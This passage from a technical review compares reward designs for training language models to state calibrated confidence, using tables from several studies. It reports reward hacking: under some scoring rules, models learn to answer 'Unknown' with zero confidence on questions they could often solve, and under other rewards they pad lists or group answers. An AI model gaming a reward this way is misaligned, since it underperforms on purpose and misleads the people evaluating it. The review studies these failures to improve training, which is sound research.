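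Because so much evidence was missing, only 27% of the set model's responses contained the right answer, so calibrated confidences would have summed to 27% on average. The reward allows sums below 100%. A model that always distributes 100% among three answers that are probably all wrong must overstate its confidence in at least one of them.

The model cannot have followed this habit as strictly as the description suggests. Puri and colleagues also compared the sum of the three confidences with how often any of the three answers was right, and found a set-level ECE of 0.44. Average confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the ECE. With an accuracy of 0.27, the sum therefore averaged no more than 0.27 + 0.44 = 0.71, assuming that the accuracy and calibration figures describe the same questions. The model had evidently learned to keep the sum below 1 on some questions, but its sums were still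 much too high.

Training faced two obstacles to lowering the sum of the confidences. If nearly all of the 32 responses to a question have confidences that sum to 1, GRPO has few or no responses with lower sums to reinforce. A lower sum would also have earned little extra reward, because the set reward divides the squared errors by three. An error of 0.31 in the first answer's confidence lowers the expected reward by about 0.03 in a set and by about 0.10 in the single-answer format. Puri and colleagues say that exploration could in principle have moved the model away from sums of 1, and they leave better exploration methods to future work.

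On DDXPlus, the same habit did little harm. Each set contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, so confidences that sum to 1 are only slightly too high. The ECE over all three diagnoses was 0.04, so the average sum was at most about 0.9. The good calibration on DDXPlus may therefore be partly due to the difficulty of the task, which happened to put the average number of correct diagnoses close to 1.

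A "None of the above" entry could make the habit of making confidences sum to 1 harmless. On an average HotpotQA question, the first answer had a 19% chance of being right and the other two about 4% each. A model could give these answers 0.19, 0.04 and 0.04 and put the remaining 0.73 on "None of the above". Wang and colleagues included this entry in their distribution format, and their trained Qwen3-8B-Base had an ECE of 0.039 on HotpotQA. Removing the entry from the prompt badly hurt the calibration of a smaller untrained model.

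This does not prove that the missing entry caused the failure. Wang and colleagues' model was right on about 42% of its questions, and its reward applied the full squared error to the top answer. A direct test would add the entry to the set format, leave it out of the reward so that the model could not increase its reward by naming nonsense answers, and keep the rest of the training the same. Puri and colleagues did not run this test.

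Fixed totals also affect how other tests measure confidence. *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a medical diagnosis benchmark for models that process images and text, normalises the probabilities of four diagnoses to sum to 1. It found that models often distributed their confidence poorly even when the list included a plausible diagnosis.

### Ranked lists without probabilities

Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained medical models on three answer formats: multiple choice, a free short answer, and a ranked list of any length. In their main experiments, they trained some copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by supervised fine-tuning on correct responses from a larger model, and others with GRPO. They used a language model to check whether free answers and list entries meant the same as the reference answer.

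Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) concluded in the first version of their paper, *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, that reinforcement learning carries over between formats better than supervised fine-tuning. In the revised version, *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models*, they instead concluded that supervised fine-tuning gives more stable results across formats, and that reinforcement learning is often more brittle, though how brittle depends strongly on the reward.

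The figures below are from the first version and, except in the last column, are percentages averaged over four medical benchmarks. Reciprocal rank runs from 0, when the correct answer is missing from the list, to 100, when it is ranked first.

| Training | Multiple choice | Free answer | Right answer on list | Reciprocal rank | Items per list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 43.2 | 40.0 | 33.1 | 2.4 |
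| Supervised, multiple choice | 39.6 | 48.0 | 57.7 | 39.7 | 141.7 |
| Supervised, free answer | 37.7 | 46.6 | 51.2 | 38.9 | 13.9 |
| Supervised, list | 10.7 | 1.2 | 48.9 | 41.9 | 2.5 |
| GRPO, multiple choice | 39.3 | 46.3 | 40.1 | 33.0 | 2.3 |
| GRPO, free answer | 36.8 | 25.2 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| GRPO, list, any position | 22.4 | 19.0 | 56.6 | 40.3 | 5.9 |
| GRPO, list, by rank | 18.2 | 21.9 | 61.6 | 44.9 | 17.0 |
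| GRPO, list, by rank with a judge | 20.5 | 30.4 | 60.9 | 48.7 | 4.5 |

As on DDXPlus, training with rewards for lists helped the model find more right answers but did not clearly improve its first one. A list with the right answer first has a reciprocal rank of 1, so the share of such lists cannot exceed the mean reciprocal rank. For the reward that ignores position, that limit is 40.3%, below the 43.2% of questions the untrained model got right when it gave one free answer.

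Rewarding rank did not by itself move right answers up the list. When the list contained the right answer, its average position was 2.07 with the reward that ignores position and 2.11 with the reward that depends on rank. The version with a judge placed it higher, at 1.64 on average.

### Longer lists and grouped answers

Adding an entry never lowers the list rewards, and the models' lists grew. The rank reward produced lists of 17 mostly different items, as expected from this incentive. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues started training from four other models, the two rewards based on matching text produced lists that averaged more than 700 items.

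Many entries in these long lists are repeats, which cannot add a right answer, so the length is not simply a strategy for earning more reward. Taveekitworachai and colleagues suspect that the models became less likely to generate the token that ends a response. The list reward did not prevent this, but it was not the only cause, since the copy that learned multiple choice by supervised fine-tuning had no list reward and still wrote 142 items on average. By contrast, AlphaMed, a model with earlier reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions, did not develop very long lists.

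The free-answer reward had a different flaw. It checked only whether the reference text appeared in the answer, so the model learned to write several answers where the prompt asked for one. The judge used for testing rejected these, and accuracy fell from 43.2% to 25.2%. When asked for a list, the model also put several answers into single entries, and only 3.6% of its lists contained an entry that the judge accepted.

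A judge prevents vague or grouped answers only if instructed to. The full prompt tells the judge to reject grouped answers, repeated terms and overly broad diagnoses such as "infection". When training used a simpler prompt, the model learned to write vague or grouped entries, and its reciprocal rank in testing was 26.2, compared with 48.7 with the full prompt.

### Rank and list length as signs of confidence

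The models in these experiments give no probabilities, so the experiments cannot show whether any of them is calibrated. A developer could give each position on the list a confidence equal to its average accuracy. But the first entry would have the same confidence on every question, so a user could not tell from these confidences that a particular list was unreliable.

Taveekitworachai and colleagues treat the average position of the right answer as reflecting confidence calibration. This is misleading, because the average leaves out every list that lacks the right answer. With a prompt that asked for reasoning, the copy with supervised multiple-choice training had an average position of 1.09, close to the ideal of 1, but only 36% of its lists contained the right answer. Without that prompt, its average position was worse, at 2.83, but 58% of its lists contained the right answer.

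List length could indicate doubt if a model wrote longer lists for harder questions. The averages don't show whether this happened, and if a model writes hundreds of entries because it fails to stop, the length of its list no longer indicates doubt.

A benchmark that accepts only one answer per question can make a model's justified confidence in another valid answer look like overconfidence, whatever format the confidence takes. Taveekitworachai and colleagues rechecked the judge-trained model's lists on 1,149 MedQA questions for which experts had marked every valid answer. The original scoring had counted 233 lists as right, and another 43 contained a valid answer other than the benchmark's reference answer.

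### Transfer between answer formats

In the main experiments, every model that learned to write lists became worse at free answers. In the most extreme case, supervised training on lists, the model kept writing lists when told to give one answer, and its free-answer accuracy fell to 1.2%. Models trained on lists with GRPO lost less free-answer accuracy and improved at multiple choice, from 13.4% to between 18.2% and 22.4%. The first version based its conclusion on this comparison. But these models' free-answer accuracy still fell by at least 12 percentage points, while supervised training on multiple choice improved every format. These results fit the revised conclusion better.

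The results are more complicated with other starting models. The next table shows accuracy before and after GRPO with the list reward that ignores position. OpenThinker3 is a general reasoning model, and m1 is a medical model trained on a larger model's responses.

| Starting model | Free answer | Right answer on list | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.2 → 19.0 | 40.0 → 56.6 | 33.1 → 40.3 |
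| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7 → 39.3 | 38.7 → 59.8 | 29.6 → 34.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.2 → 48.5 | 53.0 → 71.6 | 40.5 → 40.6 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 31.0 → 41.4 | 28.6 → 57.0 | 24.5 → 31.9 |
| m1-7B | 39.0 → 43.9 | 50.0 → 66.3 | 36.6 → 37.1 |
| AlphaMed-7B | 9.5 → 25.4 | 19.3 → 57.3 | 14.3 → 44.2 |

Qwen2.5-7B, the model in the main experiments, is the only one that became worse at free answers, and its loss depended on the training prompt. When the prompt didn't include the instruction to reason first, the same reward left free-answer accuracy at 44.5%, although the lists averaged 615 items. Training on lists can therefore improve single answers, perhaps because, as Taveekitworachai and colleagues suggest, several attempts per response give the model more to learn from.

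Some of the gains on lists have little practical value. For Qwen3-4B, the share of lists containing the right answer rose by 18.6 percentage points, but reciprocal rank rose by only 0.1, so the longer lists were barely better at putting the right answer near the top.

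## Experiments that change the reward and keep the format

Some rewards train models to give up on questions they could often answer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* tests 13 rewards in the single-number format and measures how often this happens.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on four datasets, including BigMath and DeepMath, which contain mathematics problems, and HotpotQA-Modified. HotpotQA-Modified removes two of the ten passages from each HotpotQA question, so that easy questions keep both necessary passages, medium questions keep one and hard questions keep neither. They also trained Qwen3-4B on DeepMath and HotpotQA-Modified, and Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, on HotpotQA-Modified. In every run, the model wrote its reasoning, one answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a whole number from 0 to 100.

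### Accuracy under each reward

The table gives Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy in percent on easy, medium and hard questions, in that order. All HotpotQA test questions count as hard.

| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA-Modified | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 95.4 / 75.5 / 32.3 | 53.1 / 39.4 / 41.9 | 62.7 / 42.5 / 21.0 | 65.7 |
| Squared error only | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 |
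| Logarithmic score only | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Brier-2 | 95.3 / 75.2 / 31.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 53.0 / 23.2 / 9.6 | 65.1 |
| Log-1 | 93.9 / 69.8 / 27.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 20.2 / 6.2 / 2.0 | 64.7 |
| Log-1, scaled down | 95.0 / 74.3 / 31.4 | 53.3 / 40.6 / 42.6 | 62.7 / 42.0 / 20.9 | 65.4 |
| RLCR | 95.3 / 74.8 / 31.2 | 51.1 / 38.0 / 39.8 | 63.2 / 41.8 / 20.3 | 65.0 |

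The two rewards without a correctness term made accuracy collapse on every dataset. Brier-2 and Log-1 also made it collapse on DeepMath, but reduced it only slightly on BigMath and HotpotQA.

On HotpotQA-Modified, Brier-2 and Log-1 reduced correct answers more as questions got harder. Compared with the correctness reward, Brier-2 led to 16% fewer correct answers on easy questions, 45% fewer on medium ones and 54% fewer on hard ones. For Log-1, the reductions were 68%, 85% and 90%. This fits the theory, in which a deliberate error has a higher expected reward than a real attempt when the chance of success is below 0.5 under Brier-2 and below about 0.648 under Log-1. The scaled-down logarithmic reward, which removes the incentive for deliberate errors at every confidence the models could state, caused no such losses.

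Calibration measures alone would not have shown that Log-1 had an accuracy of only 9.5% on HotpotQA-Modified. It had the best Brier score (0.042) and AUROC (0.968) of any reward with a correctness term, and the second-best ECE (0.024), because a model that answers "Unknown" with zero confidence is almost perfectly calibrated. RLCR had an accuracy of 41.7%, with a worse ECE (0.064) and Brier score (0.204).

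### Answering "Unknown" with zero confidence

Tan and colleagues print three sets of eight responses, picked as typical, from the last training step under Brier-2 on HotpotQA-Modified. For the first question, the model gave the same company name eight times, with a confidence of 60 or 70. For the second, all eight replies were non-answers such as "Unknown" or "Not provided", at confidence 0. For the third, six replies were non-answers and two were "Hog", which was wrong, at confidences of 60 and 70.

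In the mixed case, the two wrong guesses received rewards of about −0.72 and −0.97, while the six refusals received almost exactly 0. The refusals scored above the average of −0.21, so the update made them more likely. Once all eight responses are refusals, the question provides no training signal, so further training on it can't make the model guess again.

RLCR would also have favoured the refusals in this group, since the wrong guesses would have earned about −0.36 and −0.49. The guarantee against deliberate errors doesn't cover these guesses, because it applies to a model that states its true chance of success and they were badly overconfident.

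For Qwen3-4B, another language model judged whether each response was a refusal. The table covers the hard questions of HotpotQA-Modified.

| Reward | Accuracy | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.4% | 26.6% |
| Correctness only | 21.3% | 6.0% |
| RLCR | 18.9% | 25.1% |
| Brier-2 | 13.8% | 52.6% |
| Log-1 | 10.5% | 66.4% |
| Squared error only | 0.1% | 95.5% |

Training with the correctness reward made the model guess on questions it had previously refused to answer. RLCR left the refusal rate roughly where it started, with accuracy about two percentage points lower, while Brier-2 roughly doubled the refusal rate and Log-1 raised it further. Refusal rates were higher when measured with a second judge model, but the methods ranked in the same order.

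### When hacking appears

Tan and colleagues leave open what determines whether a model exploits a hackable reward, but their results suggest that question difficulty matters. With the correctness reward, Qwen2.5-3B reached about 67% accuracy on BigMath and 66% on HotpotQA, just above the break-even points of both Brier-2 and Log-1. It reached only 42% on DeepMath and HotpotQA-Modified, where the hacking occurred. The stronger Qwen3-4B did not hack the reward on DeepMath, and its accuracy under Log-1 was 79%, the highest for any reward.

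Accuracy at the start of training may matter too. Under Brier-2, if a calibrated model is right less than 25% of the time, each small drop in accuracy raises its reward. Above 25%, each small gain in accuracy raises it instead. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B answered 14% to 20% of DeepMath questions correctly at every level of difficulty, but it started at 45% on the easy BigMath questions. Qwen3-4B started at 33% on DeepMath.

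Neither explanation is complete. Under Brier-2, the finished BigMath model earned an average of 0.319 − 2 × 0.210 = −0.10 on hard questions. Refusing all of them would have earned more, but the model did not learn to hack the reward this way. Gemma is another exception. On HotpotQA-Modified, Brier-2 cut its accuracy to 29.8%, but Log-1, which should be the more dangerous reward, left it at 42.0%.

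A model can only learn to refuse more often if it sometimes refuses during training. Before training, Qwen3-4B refused 13% of the HotpotQA-Modified questions and 3% of the DeepMath questions, which may be another reason it hacked the reward only on HotpotQA-Modified.

### Average overconfidence under each reward

The next table shows average confidence minus accuracy in percentage points, so positive figures mean overconfidence. The rewards are ordered along a spectrum that Tan and colleagues propose, from overconfident to underconfident.

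| Reward | BigMath, Qwen2.5-3B | DeepMath, Qwen2.5-3B | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-3B | HotpotQA-Modified, Qwen2.5-3B | HotpotQA-Modified, Qwen3-4B | HotpotQA-Modified, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32 | 57 | 33 | 55 | 38 | 59 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 18 | 8 | 33 | 23 | 33 | 39 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 4 | 1 | 13 | 1 | 21 | 9 |
| RLCR | 2 | −1 | 12 | 6 | 15 | −6 |
| Underconfidence-4 | −4 | −4 | 11 | 6 | 16 | 2 |
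| Brier-log hybrid | 1 | −3 | 11 | 5 | 18 | 2 |

The choice of reward matters most at the overconfident end. Overconfidence-1000 barely penalizes moderate overconfidence and often left a lot of it. From Overconfidence-4 onwards, the differences between rewards are small and don't always follow the predicted order. Moving from RLCR to the Brier-log hybrid lowered Qwen2.5-3B's average confidence relative to its accuracy by 1.5 to 1.9 points on all four datasets, but raised it for the other two models. A reward biased toward underconfidence does not necessarily produce an underconfident model. On HotpotQA, every model remained at least 10 points overconfident.

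Errors in opposite directions also cancel out in the averages. On BigMath, the RLCR model was 9 points underconfident on easy questions and 19 points overconfident on hard ones. The Brier-log hybrid gave almost the same pattern.

Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, which the table leaves out, did not follow the order. It was 10 points overconfident with Overconfidence-1000, 27 with Overconfidence-1, 6 with RLCR and 35 with Underconfidence-1. Invalid formatting probably explains most of this. More than half of the test responses had an invalid format under the correctness reward, Overconfidence-1 and Underconfidence-1, although the models had followed the format at least 90% of the time by the end of training. Accuracy under these three rewards was between 45% and 51%, compared with 70% under RLCR. Tan and colleagues suggest that long responses hit the length limit, or that the lower sampling temperature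 in testing no longer suited the trained models.

Low-confidence responses can slow learning even when the reward is safe from hacking. On DeepMath, Qwen2.5-3B rose from 16% to 26% accuracy with the Brier-log hybrid, compared with 42% with the correctness reward and 41% with RLCR. Tan and colleagues suggest that an overconfident model at first earns more reward from its low-confidence responses, which are less often right, so training has fewer right answers to reinforce.

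Chance also affected the results. In some early runs on HotpotQA-Modified, with RLCR and two other rewards, Qwen2.5-3B settled on a confidence of about 10 for hundreds of steps while its accuracy rose. In one response, the model wrote in its analysis that the answer came directly from a source, yet it gave a confidence of 10, as if that were the top of the scale. RLCR can reinforce this mistake. A model that is right 40% of the time gets an average reward of 0.07 if it states a confidence of 0.10 and −0.14 if it states 0.95, although it would get 0.16 if it stated 0.40. Most of the reruns did not have this problem, and Tan and colleagues used those for their results.

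### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that when a model is overconfident, the accuracy and calibration goals of a joint reward such as RLCR conflict. They assume that the model's right responses have higher confidence, on average, than its wrong ones. Under this assumption, training for accuracy raises average confidence by making right responses more likely, but calibration requires average confidence to fall. They prove that the accuracy and calibration gradients then point in partly opposite directions.

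This proof treats accuracy as a fixed target for the confidence, although accuracy is rising. Suppose the average confidence stays at 0.9 for right responses and 0.7 for wrong ones. If accuracy rises from 40% to 50%, overall average confidence rises from 0.78 to 0.80, and overconfidence shrinks from 0.38 to 0.30. Overconfidence would shrink for any two fixed averages except 1 for right responses and 0 for wrong ones, because replacing a wrong response with a right one adds 1 to the number of right responses but less than 1 to the total confidence.

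RLCR's calibration term doesn't conflict with accuracy in an overconfident model either. At a confidence of 0.9, a wrong answer has a squared error of 0.81 and a right one 0.01. The two goals do conflict at confidences below 0.5, where a wrong answer has the smaller squared error. The correctness term outweighs this, but at a confidence of 0.1, a right answer earns only 0.2 more than a wrong one, compared with 1 under RLVR. This weak incentive is a better explanation for lost accuracy on hard questions than the conflict in the proof.

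As a remedy, Ma and colleagues propose Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), which applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens and a confidence reward only to the tokens of the confidence number. As in Bani-Harouni and colleagues' method, the model cannot raise its confidence reward by writing a wrong answer, but unlike that method, DCPO trains the answers and the confidence at the same time.

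The confidence reward is minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. The target mixes the response's own correctness (1 or 0) with the share of right answers among the eight responses to the question. If three of the eight are right and the two parts have equal weight, the target is 0.69 for a right response and 0.19 for a wrong one. This share is a less noisy estimate of the model's chance of success, but it is the same for all eight responses, so it can't help the model distinguish right responses from wrong ones.

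Tan and colleagues point out that this reward is not a proper scoring rule. In the example, a model that can't tell which of its responses are right would do best by always stating 0.19, the more common target, although its true chance of being right is 0.375.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and averaged the results over five sets of contest and textbook problems.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
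|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO, target from the group only | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| DCPO, target from the response only | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| DCPO, rewards not separated | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO's advantage over RLCR was mostly in accuracy, and it came from the hardest problems. Both methods reached 90.2% on MATH-500, but on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American math contest, DCPO reached 41.6% and RLCR 32.8%. That gap is uncertain because the contest has only 30 problems. On three programming benchmarks, average accuracy was 51.5% for DCPO, 51.4% for the correctness reward and 48.2% for RLCR. DCPO's ECE on these benchmarks was again only slightly better than RLCR's (0.175 against 0.186).

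The last row of the table supports separating DCPO's two rewards. It is weaker evidence about RLCR, which also combines its rewards but had a much lower ECE.

### Adding confidence in the reasoning

*RL-ARC* keeps RLCR's joint reward but has the model also report its confidence that its reasoning is correct, and subtracts a penalty that depends on this second number. If the answer is right, the penalty is a multiple of the squared difference between the two confidences. If the answer is wrong, it is a multiple of the squared reasoning confidence. The aim is for the model to report high confidence in its answer only when its confidence in its reasoning is also high.

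The second number depends only on whether the final answer is right, so a correct answer earns the same reward whether the reasoning behind it is sound or faulty.

The extra terms also lower the best answer confidence. If both have weight λ, the model does best by stating an answer confidence of

p / (1 + λp(1 − p)),

and a reasoning confidence of p times that number. With λ = 1 and p = 0.5, these are 0.4 and 0.2. The expected reward still rises with p, so deliberate errors don't pay, but the reward favours underconfidence. This should help on unfamiliar questions, where models trained with RLCR are usually overconfident.

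The results in the next table are consistent with this. All the models were trained on Big-Math. In-domain figures are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and out-of-domain figures are averages over six sets of factual and reasoning questions. Each cell lists the figures for RLVR, RLCR and RL-ARC, in that order.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Out-of-domain accuracy (%) | Out-of-domain ECE |
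|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9 / 54.8 / 56.5 | 0.40 / 0.22 / 0.18 | 47.6 / 46.0 / 47.3 | 0.50 / 0.20 / 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6 / 66.0 / 66.1 | 0.32 / 0.16 / 0.15 | 47.2 / 51.0 / 51.6 | 0.48 / 0.22 / 0.17 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5 / 52.1 / 56.7 | 0.35 / 0.29 / 0.25 | 40.5 / 42.1 / 43.3 | 0.53 / 0.28 / 0.19 |

RL-ARC improved ECE over RLCR in every case, with the largest gains out of domain. But out-of-domain AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was the same as RLCR's for Qwen2.5-7B (0.54) and Llama (0.64), and only slightly higher for Qwen3-8B (0.69, up from 0.66). Much of the ECE improvement could therefore come from generally lower confidence.

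### Rewarding a margin between good and bad steps

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, reward confidence during the reasoning instead of after it. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Confidence Margin (RLCM), uses a small probe rather than a written number. The probe estimates from the model's internal activations how likely the reasoning so far is to lead to a right answer.

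The training procedure cuts the reasoning off at several points and has the model answer several times from each one. A point counts as good if at least half of the answers from it are right. The margin is the probe's average confidence at good points minus its average at bad ones. If the probe gives 0.3 and 0.4 at two bad points and 0.7 and 0.8 at two good ones, the margin is 0.75 − 0.35 = 0.40. The reward is 1 for a right final answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus a tenth of the margin.

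The margin doesn't directly reward calibration, because it would be largest if confidence were always 0 or 1. The probe's training does, by using a logarithmic score to fit the probe's estimates to the share of correct answers at each point.

One experiment compared three rewards on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Over five mathematics benchmarks, the correctness reward gave 62.1% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.130, RLCR gave 61.0% and 0.189, and RLCM, which uses a margin reward, gave 61.8% and 0.091. The ECE for RLCR was measured from written confidence and the other two from probes, so the fairer comparison is between the correctness reward and RLCM, where the margin reward lowered ECE by 0.039.

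A further experiment used the same probe for every reward. The averages below cover OlympiadBench and the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

| Confidence reward | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error at the end | 47.5% | 0.247 |
| Margin at the end | 43.7% | 0.150 |
| Squared error during reasoning | 46.4% | 0.112 |
| Margin during reasoning (RLCM) | 47.1% | 0.084 |

Moving the squared error from the end of the response to points within it more than halved the calibration error. Replacing the squared error with the margin at those points brought a smaller gain. So most of the benefit came from giving the model feedback at several points. Such feedback might also help a method that uses written confidence.

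### Does rewarding calibration cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues, *RL-ARC*, and Wang, Zuo and colleagues all present their methods as remedies for a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. Damani and colleagues claim in the conference version of their paper that RLCR improves calibration with no loss in accuracy, both in-domain and out-of-domain. Their theorem also implies that accuracy and calibration don't conflict at the optimum, because the answer most likely to be right earns the most reward under both RLVR and RLCR.

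The table shows in-domain accuracy on mathematics. The difference between RLVR and RLCR within each study can be compared across studies, but the accuracy levels cannot.

| Study | Model | RLVR | RLCR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9% | 72.7% | −0.2 |
| Tan and colleagues, BigMath | Qwen2.5-3B | 67.4% | 66.8% | −0.6 |
| Tan and colleagues, DeepMath | Qwen2.5-3B | 42.4% | 40.6% | −1.8 |
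| *RL-ARC* | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | −2.0 |
| *RL-ARC* | Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | −0.6 |
| *RL-ARC* | Llama-8B, distilled | 59.5% | 52.1% | −7.4 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 60.4% | 56.5% | −3.9 |
| Wang, Zuo and colleagues | Qwen-7B, distilled | 62.1% | 61.0% | −1.1 |

On mathematics, RLCR was less accurate in every comparison, so "no loss" is too strong, but the loss was usually two points or less. The larger loss reported by Ma and colleagues depends on the baseline. Their RLVR model scored 60.4% without a written confidence, 3.9 points above RLCR, and 57.4% when it also had to write one, 0.9 points above RLCR. The table omits Qwen3-4B on DeepMath because of its formatting failures. On HotpotQA-Modified, RLCR was less accurate than the correctness reward by 0.3 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 2.1 points for Qwen3-4B, but more accurate by 2.1 points for Gemma.

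A small loss of accuracy is compatible with the theorem, which describes the best policy, not how training approaches it. Wang, Zuo and colleagues also varied the weight on the squared error and found that better calibration generally came with lower accuracy, and that no weight clearly improved both.

### Reward models that prefer confident wording

All of these rewards rely on a checker that knows the right answer. Chat models usually learn instead from a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that such reward models tend to give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, regardless of their quality. Unlike a plain correctness reward, a reward model with this bias pushes the written confidence number upwards.

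Two remedies for overconfidence have been tested on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. One adds stated confidences to the reward model's training examples, so that it learns to prefer high confidence only in good responses. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training, depending on whether the response scores above or below a running average of earlier scores. Both lowered calibration error while keeping performance close to that of standard training, and neither needs answers marked right or wrong. But the adjusted reward depends on the reward model's judgement of quality, so if people prefer a persuasive wrong answer, the language model can still learn to state it with high confidence.

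## Effects of the starting model and the training algorithm

The reward function determines which behaviour receives the highest reward, but training may never reach that behaviour. GRPO changes the probability of a response only after the model has sampled it. If the model samples eight responses to a question and all of them state a confidence of 0.95, comparing their rewards cannot show that 0.40 would have received a higher one. A model's calibration after training therefore also depends on the confidences it states before training and on how the algorithm turns rewards into updates.

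### Narrow starting confidences

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B to each of about 37,000 mathematics problems. All three models mostly gave one of a few high confidence values, whether the answer was right or wrong. Fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5.

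RLCR only partly corrected this in Qwen3-8B. After training, the model solved 91% of the problems in MATH-500 and 52% of those in MinervaMath, a harder set, but its average confidence differed by only about 10 percentage points between the two. In the in-domain tests, 68% of its responses used one of its three most common confidence values.

Wang, Luo and colleagues explain this with a formula for the policy gradient, the direction in which training moves the model. Suppose the model chooses among fixed confidence values, where value i has probability π_i and expected reward u_i, and the average reward is J. The gradient for the model's preference for value i is

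π_i(u_i − J).

A value that the model rarely writes has a small gradient, even if its reward is high. For example, a model might be right half the time on a type of question, but write 0.95 in 98% of its responses and 0.50 in the other 2%. Writing 0.50 gets 0.20 more reward on average, yet its gradient is only 0.02 × 0.198, or about 0.004. If the model wrote the two values equally often, the gradient would be 0.051, about 13 times as large. At the 2% rate, only 15% of groups of eight responses would include a 0.50.

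Their second result is a lower bound on the Brier score. If the true chance of being right is p, and the model writes a number within δ of p in a share m of its responses, the expected score is at least

p(1 − p) + δ²(1 − m).

If an answer has probability p = 0.5 of being correct, a model whose stated confidence is within 0.3 of p only 10% of the time has an expected Brier score of at least 0.25 + 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.331. The first term is unavoidable error and the second is miscalibration. This calculation shows how much keeping the wrong confidences would worsen the score, but it does not show that training will keep them.

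The gradient formula doesn't show that either, because it describes only one moment in training, and the gradient grows as the better value becomes more common. Damani and colleagues' RLCR model started with an ECE of 0.53 on HotpotQA and ended at 0.03, so a model that starts out very overconfident can still become well calibrated.

A wide range of confidences is useful only if it reflects differences in the answers' chances of being right. For any one answer, the best policy under RLCR is to write the same number every time, because random variation adds to the squared error.

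### Supervised training before reinforcement learning

As a remedy, Wang, Luo and colleagues add a stage of supervised fine-tuning, called CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning. It has three steps:

1. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each response gets a new confidence, halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's own correctness (1 or 0). If 20 of the 50 responses are right, the right ones get 0.70 and the wrong ones 0.20.
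2. The training set takes the same number of responses for each of the 100 possible confidence values. Without this step, 61% of the values would be exactly 0 or 1.
3. The model learns to write the new confidence for every response, but learns the reasoning and answer only from right responses. It can thus learn to doubt its mistakes without learning to repeat them.

The next table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. In-domain figures are averages over eight mathematics benchmarks, and out-of-domain figures over eight sets of factual and reasoning questions.

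| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Out-of-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain AUROC | Out-of-domain ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.719 | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.799 | 0.142 | 46.4% | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.824 | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.863 | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.713 | 0.182 |

CalibSFT alone, without reinforcement learning, lowered in-domain ECE as much as RLCR did. The two together did better than either alone. CalibSFT also improved average AUROC, Brier score and ECE for the other four reinforcement learning methods tested, both in-domain and out-of-domain. The gains for RLCR were much larger than the variation between three repeated runs.

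Reinforcement learning was still needed to correct CalibSFT's calibration errors. On GSM8K, CalibSFT alone left an ECE of 0.306, which must be mostly underconfidence because the model got 95% of the problems right. Half of the responses in the balanced training set were wrong, which may have taught the model to expect more errors than it makes on easy problems. RLCR then reduced the ECE to 0.028.

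One test measured the share of questions a model could answer with a statistical guarantee that its error rate stayed below 10%. For in-domain questions, this share rose from 31% with RLCR alone to 63% with CalibSFT and RLCR.

### What CalibSFT changes

CalibSFT widens the model's range of starting confidences, but it also teaches the model which answers deserve high or low confidence. After CalibSFT and RLCR, the three most common confidence values accounted for 21% of in-domain responses, down from 68% with RLCR alone. This fits the explanation based on narrow starting confidences, but learning which answers deserve more confidence could have produced the same gains in calibration.

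Wang, Luo and colleagues also ran the supervised stage without balancing the confidence values. The resulting model's three most common confidence values appeared in 92% of its responses, compared with 47% for the balanced model. The unbalanced model had a slightly better AUROC (0.817 against 0.799) and a slightly worse ECE (0.164 against 0.142). They compared the two models only before reinforcement learning. Training both with RLCR would show whether a wider range of confidence values helps when the models start with similar calibration.

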